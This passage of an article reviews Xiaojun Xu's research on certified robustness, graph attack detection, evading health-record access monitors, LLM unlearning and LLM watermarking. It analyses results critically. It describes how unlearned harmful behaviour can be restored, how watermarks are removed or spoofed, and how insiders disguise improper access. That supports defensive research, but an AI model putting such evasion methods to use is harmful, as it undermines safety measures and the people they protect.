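Suppose that such a network scores "cat" 0.6 above "dog" for some picture. To change the answer, an attacker has to close this gap, and the smallest output change that does so lowers the "cat" score by 0.3 and raises the "dog" score by 0.3. This moves the output by $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.3^2}\approx 0.42$, so the input must move at least as far. In general, no input change smaller than the gap divided by $\sqrt{2}$ can alter the answer. The defender can compute this safe radius from the scores after running the network once.

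A chain of 1-Lipschitz layers is itself 1-Lipschitz, so it is enough to control each layer. Layers that shrink every signal would satisfy the condition, but they would shrink the gaps between the scores as well. Xu and colleagues instead used orthogonal layers, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. Ordinary training would destroy this property at the first step. LOT therefore trains an unrestricted matrix $V$ and uses

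$$W = (VV^{\top})^{-1/2}\,V$$

as the layer. Multiplying $W$ by its own transpose gives the identity matrix, which is the definition of an orthogonal matrix. If $V$ is a single number, the formula just divides it by its absolute value, so 5 becomes 1 and −3 becomes −1.

Image networks mostly use convolutions, which slide a small filter across the picture. LOT uses a Fourier transform to turn each convolution into a set of separate small matrices, then applies the formula to each one. It approximates the inverse square root with ten rounds of Newton's iteration. Repeating this at every training step takes a lot of time and memory, which Xu and colleagues call LOT's major limitation. After training, the defender can calculate $W$ once and store it.

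The best earlier design, SOC, uses a matrix exponential to make its layers orthogonal. It cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, and small values of $V$ make the layer pass its input through almost unchanged. The table compares the two designs on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a safe radius of at least the stated size.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy, SOC / LOT | Certified at 36/255 (0.14), SOC / LOT | Certified at 108/255 (0.42), SOC / LOT |
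|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers | 75.3% / 76.3% | 60.4% / 62.1% | 32.4% / 34.0% |
| 15 layers | 76.4% / 76.9% | 63.0% / 63.8% | 35.5% / 36.4% |
| 25 layers | 75.2% / 76.8% | 62.0% / 64.5% | 34.9% / 37.3% |
| 40 layers | 72.6% / 76.8% | 59.0% / 63.5% | 32.9% / 36.1% |

The abstract highlights the 4.5-point gain for 40-layer networks at the smaller radius. Much of that gain comes from SOC getting worse as networks get deeper. With each design at its best depth, LOT leads by about 1.5 points. On CIFAR-100, the same comparison gives 35.5% for LOT and 34.8% for SOC. LOT also runs faster, taking 38% to 62% of SOC's time depending on depth, though the abstract puts it at a third.

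These guarantees reduce accuracy far more than RAB's do. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with about 77% for LOT, and the certified changes are tiny. A change of size 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each number by less than one of the 255 brightness steps. LOT also showed some robustness beyond its certified guarantees. When Xu and colleagues let an attacker change every number by up to eight steps, the 40-layer network still classified 28.7% of pictures correctly, compared with 11.7% for SOC.

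Xu and colleagues used more data to try to extend the guarantee to larger changes. They had one LOT network label 500,000 unlabelled pictures, then trained a second network on those and the original set. For a 20-layer network, certified accuracy at radius 0.42 rose from 36.3% to 42.4%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 77.1% to 71.9%. The extra data accounts for nearly all of the gain, since SOC reached 42.0% with the same pictures. The method hardly helped on CIFAR-100, where the first network got more than half of its labels wrong.

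### Transformers and the state of certified robustness

Xu's dissertation also presents a Lipschitz-constrained version of the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Its abstract reports "good certified model robustness" for both this model and the convolutional one, but gives no figures. Transformers are harder to constrain because of attention, the step that sets how much weight each part of the input gets. These weights depend on the input and are also multiplied by it, so no fixed constant limits how fast the output can change.

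*Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention* (2023) describes one solution, which makes the linear parts of attention orthogonal and then bounds the remaining step. It reports better results on language tasks than earlier ways of certifying Transformers. The design resembles the one in the dissertation, but the resemblance does not establish that Xu wrote the paper. On images, however, *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) tested several Lipschitz Transformers using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and none did better than a comparable network without attention.

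In their October 2026 tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues still knew of no Transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. One common replacement for attention compares parts of the input by distance, but its bound gets worse as the input gets longer, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). *LipShiFT* (2025) avoids this problem by replacing attention with an operation that shifts part of the data sideways.

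Brau and colleagues list LOT among ten ways of building 1-Lipschitz layers. A later design, BRO, keeps LOT's Fourier approach but replaces the inverse square root with reflections. In LipNeXt, another recent design, the training algorithm itself keeps the matrices orthogonal. Brau and colleagues say that such networks have narrowed the gap between measured and provable robustness. They decline to rank the designs because the best choice depends on the available memory, the architecture and the radius required. They also point out that a certificate shows only that an answer is stable, so a network that is confidently wrong about a picture will provably stay wrong about similar ones.

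They argue that these drawbacks are worth accepting because defences without proofs have repeatedly failed once researchers found better attacks. A certificate does not have this weakness, but it protects only against the kind of change its proof covers. Defenders still need other methods against attackers who can make larger changes.

### EDoG: finding false links in a graph

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as research papers, using their features and their links to other nodes. An attacker can make it misclassify a paper by adding a few citations. In *EDoG*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022) tried to find such links without knowing the original graph or the attack. Xu was the lead author, and two co-authors worked at eBay.

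A single false link usually looks out of place. EDoG trains a model to rebuild small pieces of the graph one link at a time and treats links to which the model assigns a low probability as suspicious. The training data also includes the attacker's links, but if the attacker has added only one, over 99% of the pieces don't contain it. To further reduce the influence of the attacker's links, EDoG trains another copy of the model after a simpler model has removed the most suspicious half of the links.

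This approach can fail when an attacker adds many links to the same node, because the false links make one another look normal. For example, if a paper cites three biology papers and the attacker adds citations to three physics papers, each false citation fits with the other two. The mix of subjects is still unusual, so EDoG has an outlier detector that looks for it. EDoG averages the scores of the outlier detector and the two rebuilding models for links between well-connected nodes, and uses only the rebuilding models for other links.

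Xu and colleagues tested EDoG on two citation networks and a company's private graph of transaction rules. The table shows average detection AUC across the three graphs. The Katz index, the stronger of the two main methods it was compared with, scores a link by how many other paths connect its ends.

| Attack | EDoG | Katz index |
|---|---|---|
| One added link | 0.861 | 0.850 |
| Several links to the target node | 0.755 | 0.621 |
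| Several links elsewhere in the graph | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| Up to 5% extra links, no single target | 0.728 | 0.696 |

According to the abstract, EDoG achieves an AUC above 0.8 against all four attacks, but it did so against only two, and its average is 0.79. Its clearest advantage is against the attack that adds several links to one target, which the outlier detector was designed to catch. EDoG is better suited to deciding which links to inspect first than to removing links automatically. In a graph with 5,429 links, the size of one of the citation networks, an AUC of 0.861 means that about 750 genuine links would, on average, look more suspicious than the false one.

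Xu and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows how EDoG works and adds only links that EDoG classifies as harmless. This restriction made the attacks much less effective. On one citation network, the success rate of the one-link attack fell from 47.5% to 7.0%. They tested only this strategy, so a cleverer attacker might do better.

### Hiding improper access to health records

In the other graph study, Xu took the attacker's side. Hospitals let many staff open patient records, because a delay in an emergency could be dangerous, and use software to look for improper access afterwards. *How to Cover up Anomalous Accesses to Electronic Health Records* (Xu, Hao et al., 2023), presented at the USENIX Security Symposium, examined whether someone could hide an improper access from this software. Xu was again the lead author, and the team included David Liebovitz of Northwestern University.

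The researchers used a year of access logs from a major hospital to test several graph-based detectors, some using simple rules and others using graph neural networks. They found that an insider could disguise an improper access when the software checked it, and that a disguise made for one detector often worked on others. Tampering with the detectors' training data mostly failed unless the attacker had unrealistic powers. The researchers reached similar conclusions on a dataset about intruders moving through a computer network, which suggests that the weakness is not specific to hospitals.

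## Watermarking and unlearning for language models at ByteDance

At ByteDance, Xu worked on two ways for developers to limit the misuse of language models. Unlearning changes a trained model, without retraining it from scratch, so that it no longer shows a chosen behaviour or the effect of chosen data. Watermarking adds a signal to a text that a paired detector can find but a reader should not notice.

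### Unlearning from bad examples

Yao and colleagues presented an early version of *Large Language Model Unlearning* at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023 and the full paper at the main conference in 2024.

The paper offers a cheaper alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to make a language model follow human preferences. In RLHF, developers first fine-tune the model on good answers that people wrote. They then train a second model, the reward model, on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, so that it learns to score the better answer higher. Finally, the language model generates its own answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its weights to raise their scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

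Yao and colleagues assumed that the developer has examples of bad answers but no good ones. Bad answers are easier to collect, because users report them and testers can find more automatically. At each training step, the method changes the model's weights $\theta$ as follows:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \epsilon_1 \nabla L_{\text{fgt}} - \epsilon_2 \nabla L_{\text{rdn}} - \epsilon_3 \nabla L_{\text{nor}}$$

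The numbers $\epsilon_1$, $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_3$ set the strength of the three terms.

- $L_{\text{fgt}}$ is the model's error in predicting the unwanted answers, with a minus sign in front. Ordinary training lowers this error, but here the minus sign makes training raise it, which is called gradient ascent. Suppose the model gives the word "poison" a probability of 30% after a question about how to hurt people. Gradient ascent pushes that figure down, but this term does not determine which words become more likely instead.
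- $L_{\text{rdn}}$ is the model's error in predicting unrelated answers to the same prompts. Lowering it trains the model towards sentences that are irrelevant but still grammatical.
- $L_{\text{nor}}$ measures how far the model's word probabilities on normal prompts have moved from those of the original model. Lowering it keeps the two models close.

The error on unwanted answers was a poor guide to when to stop training. In one run it had risen above 60 after about 200 batches of examples, yet the model still gave harmful answers. The model stopped giving them only after about 1,000 batches, and by then gradient ascent alone had also made its answers to normal questions nonsensical. Yao and colleagues also found that the normal examples should have the same format as the unwanted ones, because otherwise the model can learn to respond to a prompt's format and ignore its content.

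They tested the method on three models, OPT-1.3B, OPT-2.7B and Llama 2 7B. Before unlearning, each gave harmful answers to just over half of 200 harmful prompts that were not in the unlearning data. Afterwards the rate was between 1% and 7%. The table compares versions of OPT-1.3B, the only model for which they also ran RLHF. Variety is the share of distinct words or word pieces in the output, and a very low figure means the model mostly repeats itself.

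| Version of OPT-1.3B | Harmful answers | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 53% | 0.80 |
| Full RLHF | 7.5% | 0.88 |
| Unlearning without the unrelated answers | 3% | 0.10 |
| Unlearning with the unrelated answers | 7% | 0.82 |
| Unlearning with a fixed refusal instead | 3% | 0.82 |

Unlearning took about 2% of the computing time of RLHF and, according to the abstract, also achieved better alignment. The version without unrelated answers had a lower harmful rate than RLHF, but its output was mostly blanks or repeated characters, which the automatic judge counted as harmless. With unrelated answers, unlearning produced 14 harmful answers out of 200, about the same as RLHF's 15. The version that learned to reply "I can't assist it" gives the claim its best support, but in that case the developer has supplied a good answer as well as bad examples. Yao and colleagues say that nonsense is the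 best result to expect from bad examples alone.

With the unrelated answers, the output stayed readable only on OPT-1.3B. The two larger models mostly repeated a single character in response to harmful prompts. Their answers to normal questions scored about as well as before, or better, but were not always close to the original models' answers, although the paper says they were. Llama 2's score for similarity to the original model's answers fell to −1.32, compared with −0.42 when the original was scored against itself.

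For the copyright test, Yao and colleagues trained the three models on the first Harry Potter novel and then tried to make them unlearn it. They gave each model about 200 characters of the book and compared its continuation with the real text. Llama 2 leaked the text in 81% of attempts before unlearning and at most 1% afterwards, when it mostly repeated a single character. The leaks also stopped for passages left out of the unlearning data. This suggests the models had learned to recognise text resembling the book and output junk in response, in which case the book may still be in the weights.

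In their third test, Yao and colleagues had the models unlearn wrong answers to misleading questions, which cut the rate of wrong answers to new questions of this kind from between 45% and 60% to about 10%. They explain this in much the same way as before, pointing out that the model only has to learn which kinds of question not to answer and does not need to know the right answers.

### Whether unlearned material returns

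A model that avoids a subject may still contain the information. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should test much more aggressively for information that remains. Sijia Liu of Michigan State University led the paper, and Xu was ninth of 14 authors from seven institutions.

Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which either a little further training or the right prompt restored supposedly unlearned information. One unlearned model reproduced copyrighted text after researchers stored its weights at lower precision, a routine way to save memory. Unlearning in English also does not guarantee the same result in other languages. Liu and colleagues are especially doubtful about methods that leave the model's weights unchanged and rely on instructions or filters, which they say may give a false sense of security.

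They also argue that developers seldom define what the model should forget. A model that unlearns economics might be expected to keep econometrics, but the two overlap, and one fact can imply another. Tests should therefore include difficult examples of both what the model should forget and what it should keep. Ideally, the unlearned model would be compared with one retrained without the unwanted data, but retraining is usually too expensive. The TOFU benchmark avoids this expense by using invented authors who appear in no existing model's training data. Instead of fully retraining a model, researchers can fine-tune one copy on all the invented authors and another on only those it should remember.

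Liu and colleagues also note that gradient ascent, the core of the 2023 method, is sensitive to its settings and can make a model collapse. They add that a later method, negative preference optimization, reduces this risk. To make unlearning last, they suggest training against a simulated attacker who tries to recover the information, and changing only the weights that matter for that information. They would also like certified unlearning, similar to certified robustness, but existing guarantees generally apply only to smaller models.

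*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the field as in its early stages, with fundamental difficulties in defining and evaluating unlearning. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), Xiaoyu Xu of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University (not Xiaojun Xu), Du and colleagues reviewed research up to August 2026. They distinguish removing information from suppressing it, which blocks an output but may leave the information recoverable, and say that a refusal is not evidence of removal. They conclude that tests of models do not yet establish that information stays removed after later updates. Many systems also store information outside the model, in search indexes or an agent's memory, and can retrieve it from there.

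Their standard for successful removal includes testing under attack and again at later times. The 2023 experiments used new prompts, including passages quoted from the book in the copyright test to try to extract its text. The experiments did not include prompts designed to get around the unlearning, or further training to bring the information back. They are good evidence that unlearning changed the models' immediate behaviour, but weak evidence that it removed any information.

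### A watermark in the model's weights

Xu led both watermarking papers. In *Learning to Watermark LLM-generated Text via Reinforcement Learning*, which the machine-learning conference ICLR listed in 2025, Xu and colleagues put the watermark into the model itself. Earlier methods left the model unchanged and altered how it picks words. The best known, KGW, randomly splits the vocabulary in two at each step and makes the words in one part more likely. A detector then counts how many words come from the favoured part. A developer using such a method cannot safely publish the model's weights, because anyone who has them can generate text without the watermark.

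Xu and colleagues replaced the count with a trained detector, which also serves as the reward model. For a prompt $x$ and a text $y$, the detector gives a score $D(x,y)$ that should be high if the watermarked model wrote the text. Training begins with a detector that has learned to tell the original model's text from human writing, and then alternates between two steps:

1. The detector stays fixed, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to write text with higher scores. A penalty keeps it close to the original model.
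2. The language model stays fixed, and the detector trains on its latest output and on human text $y^{nw}$, minimising $D(x,y^{nw}) - D(x,y^{w})$, where $y^{w}$ is the model's text.

The model thus learns to write text that the detector recognises, and the detector gets better at recognising it. MNTD also trained a detector together with its inputs, but it could use ordinary gradient descent. That is not possible here because the language model picks its words at random, which prevents gradients from passing from the detector's score back to the model's weights. A developer who already uses RLHF can add the detector's score to the usual reward model's score and train for both at once.

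The table shows the AUC for telling the model's text from human text in two tasks, continuing news articles and answering questions safely. ITS and EXP are other methods that use a secret key when the model picks words. "Detector only" means Xu and colleagues trained a detector but did not change the language model, so there was no watermark.

| Model and task | Xu and colleagues | Detector only | KGW | ITS | EXP |
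|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, news | 0.9985 | 0.9820 | 0.9698 | 0.9976 | 0.9777 |
| OPT-1.3B, safety | 0.9997 | 0.9904 | 0.7930 | 0.8208 | 0.3224 |
| Llama2-7B, news | 0.9989 | 0.9963 | 0.9509 | 0.9979 | 0.9726 |
| Llama2-7B, safety | 0.9947 | 0.9864 | 0.8613 | 0.8177 | 0.7370 |

Most of the lead on safety questions comes from having a trained detector, since the detector alone reaches 0.99. The watermark matters more when the detector has to catch nearly all generated text. At a threshold that catches 99% of OPT-1.3B's news texts, the detector alone wrongly flags 34.6% of human texts, while the full method flags 0.9%. ITS flags none in that test, but its text scores lower on the paper's quality measure.

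Telling one model's text from another's is a harder test, and a more realistic one if the aim is to trace text to a particular model. When Xu and colleagues compared watermarked OPT-1.3B news texts with texts by Llama2-7B, AUC fell from 0.9985 to 0.9053. It rose to 0.9994 after they included the other model's text in training. For Llama2-7B on safety questions, however, the same change lowered AUC against human text from 0.978 to 0.893. A developer would also have to keep adding text from new models, and text from a model missing from the training data could still cause false alarms.

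The watermark survived paraphrasing better than the other methods, but ITS and EXP were better at surviving random word changes. After Xu and colleagues added altered watermarked texts to the training data, replacing half of the words with random ones hardly reduced AUC. That result may overstate the watermark's robustness, because a detector that never sees garbled human text can learn to treat garbling itself as a sign of the watermark. The paraphrasing result is more convincing, because training on the output of one paraphrasing program also made the watermark more robust against another.

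Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs suitable training data and a lot of compute for fine-tuning, though less of both if the developer is running RLHF anyway. Detection also takes more compute than with earlier methods because it requires running a language model. They leave open whether an old detector still works after the developer updates the model. The same uncertainty applies to the plan to publish watermarked weights, since anyone who downloads them can train the model further.

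### Hiding a message in a paraphrase

The first watermark can only indicate whether a text came from the model. *Robust Multi-bit Text Watermark with LLM-based Paraphrasers* describes a way to hide a message, such as a user's number, in any text, including text that a person wrote. Xu and colleagues trained two small language models to paraphrase in slightly different ways, one for bit 0 and the other for bit 1. To hide the message 101, the model for 1 rewrites the first sentence, the model for 0 rewrites the second, and the model for 1 rewrites the third. A classifier then reads one bit from each sentence.

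Xu and colleagues first trained the two paraphrasers on the same task while making their word probabilities differ as much as possible. They then trained the paraphrasers and the classifier in turn, as in the earlier paper. The reward combined the number of bits the classifier read correctly with a score for keeping the original meaning. Giving more weight to meaning made the paraphrases more faithful but the bits harder to read.

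A text of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, held 5.57 bits on average. The classifier read 95.6% of bits correctly, compared with 76.6% for the best alternative. The AUC for telling watermarked texts from ordinary ones was 0.998, compared with 0.939 for Waterfall, the best alternative on that measure. Xu and colleagues ran Waterfall at a much lower strength than its developers had used, because stronger settings spoiled the small model's paraphrases.

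If errors are independent, the chance of reading five bits correctly is $0.956^5$, or about 80%. Numbering a million users takes 20 bits, which would need about 460 tokens and would be read correctly only about 41% of the time. Xu and colleagues improved accuracy by paraphrasing each text five times and keeping the version whose watermark was easiest to read. This raised bit accuracy above 99%, at which five bits would be read correctly about 95% of the time. The AUC of over 99.99% in the paper's abstract also depends on this repeated paraphrasing.

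With a threshold that wrongly flags one ordinary text in 10,000, the detector caught 78% of watermarked news articles similar to those in the training data. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught 92.1% of watermarked texts in one collection of chatbot answers but 1.8% in another, and 19.3% of watermarked general web articles. AUC was at least 0.988 on all three of these other datasets, so it barely reflects the low detection rates. To reach such a low false-alarm rate, the detector must use more than the five or six bits themselves, because random bits would match a given five-bit message once in 32 tries. Presumably it also uses the classifier's confidence in each bit.

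Paraphrasing the text again seriously damages the watermark. After Llama 2 reworded the watermarked texts, the classifier read only 71.4% of bits correctly. At that rate, it would read five bits all correctly less than one time in five. Training on reworded texts raised bit accuracy to 84.9%, but the share of texts detected at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 43.9% to 36.8%. Xu and colleagues point out that no training can fully solve the problem, because a paraphrase might happen to restore the original text, which contains no watermark.

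To check that the watermark was hard to notice, Xu and colleagues showed a GPT model ten sentences from each of the two paraphrasers and asked it to sort 2,000 new ones by paraphraser. It got 57% right, which they call close to guessing. That is fair for a single sentence, but 57% over 2,000 sentences is far more than chance would produce, so someone with many watermarked sentences could probably detect the difference between the paraphrasers.

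Neither paper tests spoofing, in which an attacker makes other text look watermarked, for example to blame a company for something its model did not write. The 2024 paper only suggests that its watermark might be less vulnerable because it follows no simple rule that an attacker could copy. An, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking*, made resistance to spoofing a training goal. They returned to favouring some words over others, as KGW does, but used reinforcement learning to choose the words. Their rewards cover detection, text quality, and resistance to both removal and spoofing, with extra terms to stop the system from earning high rewards in unintended ways. They report notably better resistance to spoofing without doing worse on the other goals. However, a watermark that favours words during generation probably lacks the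 main advantage of Xu's 2024 design, that developers can publish the weights.

### Views on misuse and trust

Xu's published views on misuse appear in co-authored papers, so they are shared positions. Yao, Xu and Liu argue that a developer with little money should stop harmful answers before trying to produce helpful ones. They think one harmful answer can do more damage than many good answers can make up for: "It takes years to build trust and only seconds to destroy." For the same reason, they would rather a model give no answer than a wrong one. Their slides for NeurIPS 2024 present unlearning as a quick way to adapt a model when policies change.

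In *Rethinking*, Xu and 13 co-authors call for regulation of unlearning, including rules on consent and on how long companies may keep data. They suggest that developers publish a card for each use of unlearning, listing the data they tried to remove and their test results. They also see unlearning as an alternative to orders that make a company destroy a whole model. The US Federal Trade Commission demanded this of the weight-loss company WW International, whose app had illegally used children's health data.

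Xu, Yao and Liu present watermarks as a way to track the misuse of language models. In the later watermarking paper, Xu and four co-authors add a second purpose, protecting human writers' copyright, but warn that people could use the method to send hidden messages.
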